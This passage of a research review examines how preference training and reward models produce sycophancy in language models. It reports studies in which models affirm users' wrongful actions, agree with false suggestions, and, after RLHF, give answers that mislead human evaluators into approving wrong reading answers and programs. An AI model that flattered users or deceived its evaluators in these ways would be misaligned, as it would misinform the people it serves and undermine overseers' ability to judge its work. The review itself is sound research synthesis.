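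The crowd-workers were not the users who held these beliefs, so an answer that agreed with the user did not flatter the workers. When they chose the falsehood, they probably did so because it had persuaded them or because they already believed it. This suggests that they lacked knowledge, which a developer could try to supply by letting annotators look things up. Sharma and colleagues withheld that help deliberately, to test how well people supervise answers outside their expertise.

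The difficulty scale is rough. Claude 2 gave 76 per cent of the misconceptions a less than 1 per cent probability of being true, so most of the scale separates claims it rated as nearly certain to be false. Each level holds about 33 claims, so 45 per cent of a level is about 15 claims. The hardest level includes plain errors such as "all rocks are solid", but also claims about the benefits of learning music or foreign languages, where a reader could reasonably dispute the official correction. The paper warns that some of its misconceptions may be true and recommends a larger, better-checked set for a definitive test.

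### When the evaluator is the person being advised

In everyday use, the person judging an answer is often the person it is about. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined requests for advice about personal conduct. They found that, across 11 language models, AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the request involved deception or illegality. This is a relative increase, so if people affirmed 40 actions in 100, the models would affirm about 60.

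The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of the cases, in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted reply on Reddit explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o instead praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

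How people rated such answers matters more for preference-based training. Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. The study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that in both of its experiments participants rated a sycophantic model's responses higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more likely to say they would return to it. Yet even a single interaction with it left people less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict they had asked about.

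A reward model that copied these quality ratings perfectly would give affirming answers higher scores. Having more careful people give the same kind of rating might not help, since the effects in the preprint appeared across a broad population, not only among vulnerable or inexperienced users.

An exploratory analysis in the preprint suggests why the ratings and the consequences diverge. The sycophantic model's answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. A user who rates such an answer straight away has only their own account of events and a reply that accepts it, so they can rate it honestly without knowing what a better answer would have told them. The preprint proposes this narrower focus as a possible mechanism but did not test it separately.

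The crowd-workers in the misconception test mostly favoured the truth, while participants here favoured affirmation. This may be because only the participants had something at stake, which would fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that bias is worst when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell. The misconception test asked about facts and recorded choices between two answers. This study asked about conduct, where no answer key exists, so it used other people's responses as the standard, and it recorded ratings after an interaction. To test the conjecture, researchers would have to show the same answers to the user and to a bystander, under the same instructions.

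### How a user's suggestion moves a reward model's score

Newer studies have measured the bias in reward models alone. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models: three from the Skywork family, one from AllenAI, and an older one built on the small language model DeBERTa. They drew questions from four sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and kept only those on which the reward model scored the correct option highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer, and checked how often the reward model favoured that answer.

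The running example would pass the filter if the reward model scored 36 above 38 when a user asks only for 15 per cent of 240. It would count as agreement with a wrong suggestion if the model scored 38 higher once the user added "I think the answer is 38." The filter improves on earlier tests by excluding questions where the reward model doesn't already score the correct answer higher, since favouring the user's suggestion might be reasonable in those cases. An ideal reward model would score 0 in the first column below and 100 in the second. The last column gives accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models.

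| Reward model | Agrees with wrong suggestion | Agrees with right suggestion | RewardBench 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 85.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 26.4% |

Even the most resistant reward model favoured the wrong suggestion on nearly a quarter of the questions that it had got right. These figures are averages, and the rates differed widely between subjects. Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the wrong suggestion on 51 per cent of school mathematics problems but on only 12 per cent of questions in PlausibleQA, a general question-answering set.

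The second column shows that Skywork-Llama-8B, which had ranked the correct answer highest on all these questions, stopped doing so about one time in ten when the user suggested that same answer. Deference can't explain this. Adding a sentence to the prompt seems to disturb the scores in other ways, which may also account for some of the agreement with wrong suggestions. DeBERTa favours the user's answer about equally often whether it is right or wrong. AllenAI-Llama-8B comes closest to plain deference, agreeing almost every time when the user is right and 58 per cent of the time when the user is wrong.

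Shapira and colleagues measured something closer to the quantity in their theorems. They had a language model write 128 responses to each of a set of prompts in which the user suggests an answer to a question or challenges the assistant's previous answer. Hidden instructions told the model to support the user's position in 64 of the responses and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and all trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when they tentatively suggested one.

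Corrections therefore scored higher on most prompts. Whether training would raise agreement overall depends on how many prompts favour each answer and how large the gaps in score are. Suppose that agreement scores higher on 35 per cent of prompts and that every gap matches the 60:40 split in the earlier worked example. At pressure 5, average agreement would stay at almost exactly its starting rate of 30 per cent, because the falls on some prompts would cancel the rises on others, but the policy would have become much worse on those 35 per cent of prompts. If agreement scored higher on 40 per cent of prompts, the average would rise to about 34 per cent.

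The different instructions may also have produced different styles. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may favour an encouraging or assertive tone whatever the facts, and they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts also don't clearly involve a false belief. One of the paper's three worked examples asks for the assistant's favourite colour, with the user suggesting blue. In one of the prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so favouring agreement would not be a fault. The 30 to 40 per cent figure therefore suggests that the gap is common in public reward models, but it is not a precise estimate.

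### Which biases a simple correction removes

If the fault were a crude habit in the reward model, a developer might be able to remove it without collecting new comparisons. Fein and colleagues tried this. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, h, from which it computes the score. To find the part of h that encodes length, they averaged it over long correct answers, subtracted the average over short correct answers to the same questions, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p. They then removed whatever part of h lay along it:

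$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

When α is 1, the component along that direction no longer affects the score. The method needs no retraining and only a small set of labelled examples, but it can only remove a bias whose main signal lies along one or a few directions.

Length was one such bias, though not always in the expected direction. DeBERTa picked the correct answer over an incorrect one 50 per cent of the time when the correct answer was short and 84 per cent when it was padded. AllenAI-Llama-8B did better on short correct answers (81 per cent) than on long ones (56 per cent). Its developers had curated the training data to stop it rewarding length, and Fein and colleagues think such efforts went too far. After the correction, AllenAI-Llama-8B chose long correct answers 76 per cent of the time. DeBERTa's rate fell to 47 per cent, which suggests that it had been rewarding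 length and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

The correction also nearly eliminated a bias against expressions of doubt. Without it, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer cut the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Raters in the hh-rlhf data also valued an authoritative tone, so reward models may have inherited this bias from people, although no one has traced it from those comparisons to these models. The correction reduced a third bias, for or against answers based on their position in a list, in some models but barely changed it in others.

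Sycophancy was hard to remove. Fein and colleagues found a direction that separated answers agreeing with the user's suggestion from answers disagreeing with it, and removed it in the same way. On one set of reasoning questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 37 to 16 per cent. But on questions it had originally got wrong, it also accepted correct suggestions less often, 17 per cent of the time instead of 57. On mathematics problems, AllenAI-Llama-8B benefited from correct suggestions 28 per cent of the time, down from 96, and its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76 to 89 per cent.

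Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is entangled with useful signals inside the reward model. Their method also suggests a simpler reason: they built the direction by contrasting agreement with disagreement, without marking whether the user was right. Removing it was therefore likely to suppress agreement with users who are right as well as with users who are wrong. Length is different because, when correctness is held fixed, a developer has no reason to reward or penalize padding. The minimal penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived applies only where the user's belief is false, so it requires knowing whether the user is right, which this correction doesn't take into account. Sycophancy in reward models may still be correctable, but the correction probably needs information about which users are mistaken.

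### What a benchmark score leaves out

Developers usually choose between reward models by their scores on a shared benchmark. One such benchmark, RewardBench 2, consists of prompts in areas such as safety, reasoning and chat, each with a chosen answer and one or more rejected ones. A reward model does well if it scores the chosen answer above the rejected ones. A model with high accuracy may still disagree with the raters whose preferences it was trained on, because the benchmark's labels come from elsewhere, and it may do badly on kinds of prompt that the benchmark rarely includes.

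Among the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, benchmark accuracy is only loosely related to resistance to wrong suggestions, so picking the higher-scoring of two models can mean picking the more sycophantic one. The least accurate model is the most easily swayed, and the two most accurate are the hardest to sway. But Skywork-Llama-8B scores higher than Skywork-Qwen-8B and agrees with wrong suggestions more often. AllenAI-Llama-8B scores 10 points higher than Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, and its rate of agreement with wrong suggestions is 15 points higher.

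The corrections demonstrate this more cleanly because they compare a reward model with an altered copy of itself. Before the correction for doubt, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a blunt wrong one on 27 per cent of mathematics problems, and afterwards on 68 per cent. Its RewardBench 2 accuracy only fell from 89.4 to 89.3 per cent. Because the two versions score almost the same on the benchmark, those scores can't predict how readily a policy trained on each would admit uncertainty.

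Large changes on constructed pairs sometimes have little effect on which answers get selected. When Fein and colleagues used their length correction to choose the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions, average accuracy across the five reward models rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. They trained no policies, and they caution that the starting policy, the training algorithm and the sampling method may all affect which biases spread. They also cite Malik and colleagues (2026), the team behind RewardBench 2, who observed that RLHF works better when the reward model and the policy start from the same language model. A score for the reward model alone cannot capture this, because the same reward model would suit some policies better than others.

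Measuring the behaviour in question directly works better. Shapira and colleagues grouped prompts by whether the reward model gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user or to answers that corrected them. They then used the reward model to select the best of N answers from a different language model, which had not been told to agree or correct. As N grew, the selected answers agreed more often on the first group of prompts and less often on the second, as the theorem predicts. The test is partly circular because the same reward model defined the groups and selected the answers. Still, scores for answers that one model was instructed to write predicted the pattern in another model's uninstructed answers. This supports measuring agreement directly before training, though selecting among a fixed model's answers doesn't reproduce everything that happens when training changes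 the model. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the Claude 2 reward model, some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell.

### Putting people and reward models side by side

Of these studies, only the misconception test gave people and a reward model the same pairs, but its percentages measure different things for each. A reward model always scores the same answer in a pair higher, while people disagree about which is better. Suppose raters choose the correction 60 per cent of the time on every pair. Individual raters then pick the sycophantic answer 40 per cent of the time, and a majority of five picks it about 32 per cent of the time by chance. A reward model that had learned these preferences perfectly would score the correction higher on every pair, so it would appear never to prefer the sycophantic answer. A fair comparison needs either to use enough raters per pair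 to show which answer most of the population prefers, or to compare the probabilities implied by the reward model's scores with the raters' actual split.

The judges should also be the people the reward model learned from, or people like them. The Claude 2 reward model learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness, so a difference between its preferences and those of a new group of crowd-workers wouldn't show that it had copied its original judges badly. There are no human choices for the answers that Fein and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues scored. If a reward model favours 38 after the user suggests that number, it might be copying raters who do the same, or it might have learned from other prompts that echoing the user is usually right.

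The three Skywork reward models offer indirect evidence for separating these explanations. They share a training pipeline but started from different language models, so evaluator bias was presumably the same for all three. Their agreement with wrong suggestions ranges from 24 to 43 per cent, which suggests that the choice of starting model also affects this rate. The filter complicates the comparison because it left each reward model only the questions it could answer, and the smallest probably had an easier set. The two 8-billion-parameter models are closer in size and still differ by 7 points.

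## Training against an improved reward model

Testing a reward model on a fixed set of answers doesn't show what a policy will learn when it is trained to score highly on that model. Researchers have therefore kept the same source of feedback, changed the reward model, and either trained a policy against it or used it to select answers. Some of these changes make the reward model match its evaluators' judgments more closely, while others override those judgments with an outside standard.

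### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the standard early experiment, which Lambert describes, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels.

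Two simple curves described how the gold score changed as the team optimised a policy against a fitted model. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. The gain in gold score was then approximately

$$d\,(a - b\,d) \;\text{ for best-of-}N, \qquad d\,(a - b \log d) \;\text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

Here a sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and b sets how soon the gains turn into losses. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). If a better reward model halves b and leaves a unchanged, the developer can optimise twice as far before the peak, and the gain at the peak doubles.

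Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. So did more comparisons, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A stronger KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping early.

This is a good argument for bigger reward models and more data when the problem is a poor copy of the judge. But suppose the gold model had the 60:40 preference for agreement from the earlier worked example. Training at pressure 5 would raise agreement with the false belief from 30 to 76 per cent, and the average gold score would rise from 0.12 to 0.31, with a correction scored as zero. In the experiment, this would count as progress. A more accurate copy of the gold model would let the gold score keep rising for longer, and detecting the flaw would require a measure that did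 not come from the judge.

### Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model

Sharma and colleagues used three such measures. For feedback sycophancy, they asked the model to comment on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, and measured how much more positive the comments were when the user claimed to like the text rather than dislike it. For answer sycophancy, they measured how a user's tentative suggestion changed the model's accuracy on factual questions. For mimicry, they wrote 300 prompts that credited one of 15 famous poems to the wrong poet, and counted how often the model's analysis repeated the mistake without correcting it.

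Sharma and colleagues then selected answers with best-of-N, using the reward model that had trained Claude 2. Feedback sycophancy rose as N grew, while the other two forms fell. The reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 also increased some forms of sycophancy but not others. They suggest that sycophancy is only one of several things the reward model rewards. The pattern would make sense if accuracy is another. A reward model can learn to recognise the correct poet's name, but feedback on a weak poem that its author loves has no correct answer to recognise, so nothing offsets the reward for praise.

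The team also built a comparison reward model without any new training. They used the same Claude 2 reward model but prefixed each conversation with an exchange in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. Selecting answers with this version gave more truthful ones than selecting with the ordinary version. The ordinary reward model therefore failed to select better answers that it could have identified, so a lack of knowledge can't explain all of its errors.

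This change imposed the developer's preference for truth through the prompt. It did not make the reward model more faithful to its evaluators, and the scores still came from what the model had learned from its original human and AI judges. The change is easy to make, but it can only draw on what the reward model has already learned. If neither the judges nor the reward model can recognise that 15 per cent of 240 is 36, prompting for the truth won't help.

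### Whether sycophancy comes from preference training at all

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or early fine-tuning must have contributed. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) had also found sycophancy in models without RLHF. In its prompts, a user gives a short biography that reveals a view on politics, philosophy or language-technology research, then asks a question with two possible answers. The largest models, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view more than 90 per cent of the time on the philosophy and language-technology questions. The rate was similar whether a model had extensive RLHF or none. Perez and colleagues pointed out that internet text contains many conversations between people who agree with each other, and that a pretrained model learns to continue such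 conversations.

If that is the main source, much of the effort spent on reward models is misdirected. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tests this objection most directly. It examines three open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. After pretraining, each model went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example answers, and then preference training. Two of the models then went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

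Yang and colleagues ran three tests on every copy. The pushback test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The opinion test uses the prompts from Perez and colleagues. The social test covers personal advice and loaded statements, and averages how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
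|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
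| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it in four others. Supervised fine-tuning had much larger effects. It raised the social scores by 27 to 35 points and the opinion scores by 8 to 20, while making the models less likely to give in to pushback. The biggest rise in any stage after supervised fine-tuning was almost 12 points on the opinion test, in OLMo 3's last stage.

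To see which training data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. In two of the three model families, preference and supervised data scored about the same on average, but there was far more supervised data. The top four datasets for every model were supervised. The researchers describe this evidence as suggestive, not causal.

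Their results make it hard to argue that preference training creates most of the sycophancy in these three models, but we can learn less from them about human evaluators or reward models. The preference stage used DPO or a similar method, which has no separate reward model to improve. Tülu 3's developers had GPT-4o rate the answers in their preference data, so that stage mostly reflects GPT-4o's preferences. If preference-trained assistants wrote some of the supervised fine-tuning examples, the new model could also pick up the effects of their preference training by imitation.

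Percentage points also understate the effect near the top of the scale. Tülu 3's rise from 84.8 to 92.0 per cent on the opinion test doubles the odds of agreement. The same change in odds would raise a model from 30 to 47 per cent.

In Shapira and colleagues' best-of-N test, agreement moved in the direction the reward gap predicted. They also tested the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing two public versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One had only supervised fine-tuning. The other started from that version and was trained further with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm most used in RLHF. The PPO version was more sycophantic on their full set of prompts. The reward gaps they measured don't fully explain this, because the reward models they tested scored corrections higher on most prompts. Because they compared only one ready-made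 pair of models, we also can't tell which feature of the PPO training was responsible.

The objection is right about where much of the behaviour starts, but the reward still matters because optimisation reweights the answers a model already gives. A reward that clearly favoured correction would have lowered the high scores in the table, but in most of the nine comparisons they stayed about the same after the preference stage. A developer who wants less sycophancy can change the supervised examples or use the reward to remove the behaviour those examples taught.

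### Subtracting a penalty for sycophancy

Papadatos and Freedman tried to use the reward in this way in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and computes a weighted sum. They trained one to detect signs of sycophancy inside the reward model and subtracted its output from the score:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \lambda \times (\text{probe's sycophancy score})$$

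A larger λ increases the penalty. Using best-of-N sampling to select answers by the new score reduced sycophancy in several open models. Shapira and colleagues treat this result as practical support for the penalty they derived, which has the same form but uses the λ that changes the policy as little as possible.

The probe's penalty overrides the evaluators' preferences. Their comparisons record only which answer they liked, so someone has to add labelled examples of sycophancy before a probe can detect it. If the probe responds to agreement in general, the penalty will also discourage agreement with users who are right, as the correction by Fein and colleagues did.

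Shapira and colleagues are fairly unimpressed by lower sycophancy scores alone. They note that a developer with a reliable detector can reduce sycophancy by penalising it directly. They think it matters more whether the developer can do this while keeping the other benefits of preference training.

### When a penalty on one trait raises another

Side effects can appear where nobody is checking. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that penalising one unwanted trait often shifts optimisation pressure onto another trait that the reward model also favours. In their main experiment, which concerns length, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, against a public Skywork reward model for 600 steps. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's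 average.

Some runs had a length penalty of λ points for every 100 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Four runs used each value of λ (0, 4 and 8). The table compares the runs without a penalty (λ = 0) with those at λ = 8.

| Measure | No penalty | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
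| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the probability that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence is uninformative. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused the damage. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the training had worked. There was also no statistically significant change in how often the model switched its answer to suit the user.

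It is less certain that "pressure" moved from length to confidence. Expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty discourages it directly, and a model with less room to write may also answer trivia questions less carefully. Lamparth and colleagues accept the point about doubt and treat it as one way the shift happens, and the result for a developer is the same either way.

A simplified version of their theory shows how removing one incentive can release another. Suppose the reward pays $g_i$ for each unit of trait i, and the traits follow a bell curve among the starting model's answers. Training at pressure k then moves the average of trait j by

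$$k \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\text{trait } j, \text{trait } i)\; g_i$$

Suppose length and confidence are measured in standard deviations, the reward rises by 0.4 per unit of length and 0.2 per unit of confidence, and the pressure is 1. Suppose also that longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. Training then makes answers 0.3 longer and leaves confidence unchanged, because the direct reward for confidence (0.2) exactly offsets the loss of confidence that comes with rewarding length (0.5 × 0.4). If the developer removes the reward for length, training instead makes answers 0.1 shorter and 0.2 more confident, because the reward for length no longer masks the effect of the existing reward for confidence.

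If the starting model's longer answers are more confident, with a correlation of +0.5, the same correction has the opposite side effect. Training raises confidence by 0.2 with the correction, compared with 0.4 without it. The reward model and the correction are identical in both cases. A benchmark of fixed answers gives the same result for both because it contains no information about the policy the developer will train.

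Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version. They construct four starting models for which every score on the fixed answers is the same, even if the benchmark uses the true reward of each answer. With the first model, the correction works without side effects. With the second, it works but shifts another trait. With the third, it does harm by shifting another trait, and with the fourth, it does harm by removing something useful. Telling these outcomes apart requires measuring several traits in the trained policies, including traits the correction did not target. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more starting models.

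They also retested two published corrections by selecting answers with best-of-N. One removes the relationship between length and reward across a whole dataset, and on a set of general instructions it cut the average correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models now scored shorter answers higher. In three of them, this tendency was stronger than the original one. On school mathematics problems, one reward model's selections became 3.6 points less accurate. The other correction, from Fein and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this paper, still improved results with four of the five reward models.

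The team surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Twelve improved the trained or selected answers, but their developers had not measured the side effects on other traits.

The evidence of substitution is indirect for sycophancy itself. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, but the training runs did not show this.

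A length penalty overrules evaluators if they prefer long answers, but if the reward model learned to favor length by accident, the penalty may bring its scores closer to what evaluators want. The experiment included no human judges, so it can't distinguish between these cases. Its finding that the penalty did harm rests on trivia accuracy, a standard independent of evaluators' preferences.

### A reward made of readable criteria

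Most reward models return one number with no explanation, so a developer learns about a bias only by testing for it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward from criteria that people can read. They had a language model turn Anthropic's published constitution, a long document on how its Claude models should behave, into 329 criteria, and used 89 of them in the experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of an answer's scores on the criteria.

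Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored candidate answers on the criteria and ranked them from best to worst, with the constitution provided for the ranking. The researchers then chose the criterion weights that best predicted the rankings, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to lists longer than two. The evaluator was therefore the same model that would later be trained.

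The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Telling an evaluator to disapprove of sycophancy evidently doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will choose less sycophantic answers. A single weight among 89 needs careful interpretation, though, because a sycophantic answer may also have some other quality that the evaluator liked and the criteria measured badly.

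To apply the sycophancy criterion, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh answer, and checks whether the substance has changed. If a model rates a poem 2 out of 5 without knowing the user's opinion, but 4 out of 5 when the user says they love it, the second answer scores as sycophantic. If the rating instead drops to 1, the answer scores on a companion criterion for showy independence, and the researchers penalised both.

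This standard has a practical advantage over the penalty Shapira and colleagues derived, because nobody has to know whether the user is right. If a model answers 36 to a neutral question and 38 after the user suggests 38, comparing the two answers exposes the change. The comparison would miss a model that answers 38 both times, but that is an ordinary error, not sycophancy.

To test the penalty, Gaebler and colleagues gave each of 1,000 poems and mathematical solutions five candidate reviews, one for each rating from 1 to 5. They used the adjusted reward to pick one review per text and fine-tuned the model to imitate the picks. They then measured how much its rating of a text changed depending on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. Heavier penalties substantially reduced this gap in all three models, and the improvement carried over to arguments, which the training had not included.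 With the strongest penalties, the gap was smaller than in any of the existing models tested for comparison. Some of the gap remained, partly because the grading was imprecise.

Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable as the researchers changed the weights, though some of the fine-tuned models scored below the originals. Raising the weight on helpfulness had a clearer drawback, because it also made the models more helpful with harmful requests.

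These experiments put less optimization pressure on the reward than the GRPO runs did. They used the reward only to choose among a few prepared answers, so the policy couldn't search for new ones that score well by exploiting a grader's mistakes. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning might produce reward hacking, and that training could push the policy toward a trait the criteria leave out. They trained one model per setting, so the results don't show how much repeated runs would vary.

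The penalty on sycophancy explicitly overrules the evaluator, but another of their experiments limited the evaluator's influence without overruling any particular choice. They took preferences about which of two jobs to recommend to a person and altered a growing share of them to match gender stereotypes. Conventional reward models trained on the altered preferences learned the stereotype and passed it on to the policy, even when the task changed from jobs to films. The reward built from criteria passed on very little of it. One criterion records whether a person's gender changed the recommendation, but none records which gender benefits, so the weights could barely represent the stereotype.

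The conventional reward models did better on the usual test, fidelity to the preferences they were given. The reward built from criteria produced better policies because it could not fully reproduce those preferences. This protects only against preferences that the criteria leave out. Sycophancy was one of the criteria, so Gemma's preference for it was reflected in the reward's weights until the researchers changed them by hand.

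## The disputed experiment on misleading human evaluators

Wen and colleagues trained language models on a reading task and a programming task, then paid people to judge whether answers from before and after training were right. Experiments that alter or penalise a reward model rarely include human judgments of the trained policy's writing. Wen and colleagues concluded that training made wrong answers more convincing while barely improving correctness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), reviewed the code and argued that major bugs may explain much of the result.

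### Two tasks and three rewards

Sharma and colleagues had got their well-written falsehoods by telling a model to deceive its readers. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training also produces such answers, so they neither told their model to deceive nor designed the training examples or rewards to encourage deception.

The reading task uses QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to choose an option and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit determined the correct option. The true reward was 1 for choosing that option and 0 for choosing the other.

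The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems. Each problem has about 34 unit tests on average, which run a program on a chosen input and check its output. The true reward was 1 if the policy's program passed every test.

The main training runs used neither true reward. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy against each of two reward models. The task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on 8,525 answers with arguments, taken from an earlier study that gave its evaluators no time limit. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors give two models the same prompt and pick the better answer.

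For programming, nobody had collected enough human verdicts to fit a reward model, so the team wrote a rule instead. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the rule gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest official tests. Judged by correlation, the rule approximated hurried human judgement well. Its rewards correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another and 0.49 between the true reward and the evaluators.

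The policies were small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. The team fine-tuned them on example answers, then trained them with PPO.

### What the evaluators approved

The 35 reading evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which option was right, using the question, the passage, and the policy's answer and argument. The programming evaluators were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct verdicts and had already dismissed ten candidates for each task, including some who blindly agreed with the model or cheated. The remaining evaluators were probably harder to fool than most annotators.

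Each task had 250 questions. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which policy had written an answer. Evaluators gave their confidence on a five-point scale, and anything above 50 per cent counted as approval. The table compares the policies before and after training. The last row covers only questions that both policies got wrong.

| Measure | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
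|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of all answers | up 9.4 points | up 6.0 points | up 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Approval of wrong answers (false-positive rate) | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed. Chandna and colleagues put accuracy in the original experiment, on the reading task with the general reward, at about 52 per cent before training and 50 per cent after, which is what guessing would score.

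The first two rows of the table also reveal where the extra approval went. Approval minus correctness equals the share of answers that evaluators wrongly approve minus the share they wrongly reject, and the error rate is the sum of those two shares. So

$$\text{change in wrong approvals} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta\text{error} + \Delta\text{approval} - \Delta\text{correctness}\right)$$

If correctness stayed level, wrongly approved programs rose by about 14 in 100, which accounts for essentially all the extra approval. On the reading task, wrong approvals rose by about 8 in 100 with the general reward, and wrong rejections fell by 1. With the task-specific reward, wrong approvals rose by about 11 in 100, but wrong rejections also rose by about 5. The policy trained with that reward therefore made evaluators worse at judging correct answers too, so "more convincing" doesn't describe it very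 well.

The evaluators did not try less hard when judging the trained policy. Reading evaluators used their full three minutes for both policies, and programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71 per cent of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76 per cent with the general reward and 90 per cent in programming. There were only ten programming evaluators, and the programming result just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049). These tests account for differences between evaluators but not for differences between repeated training runs.

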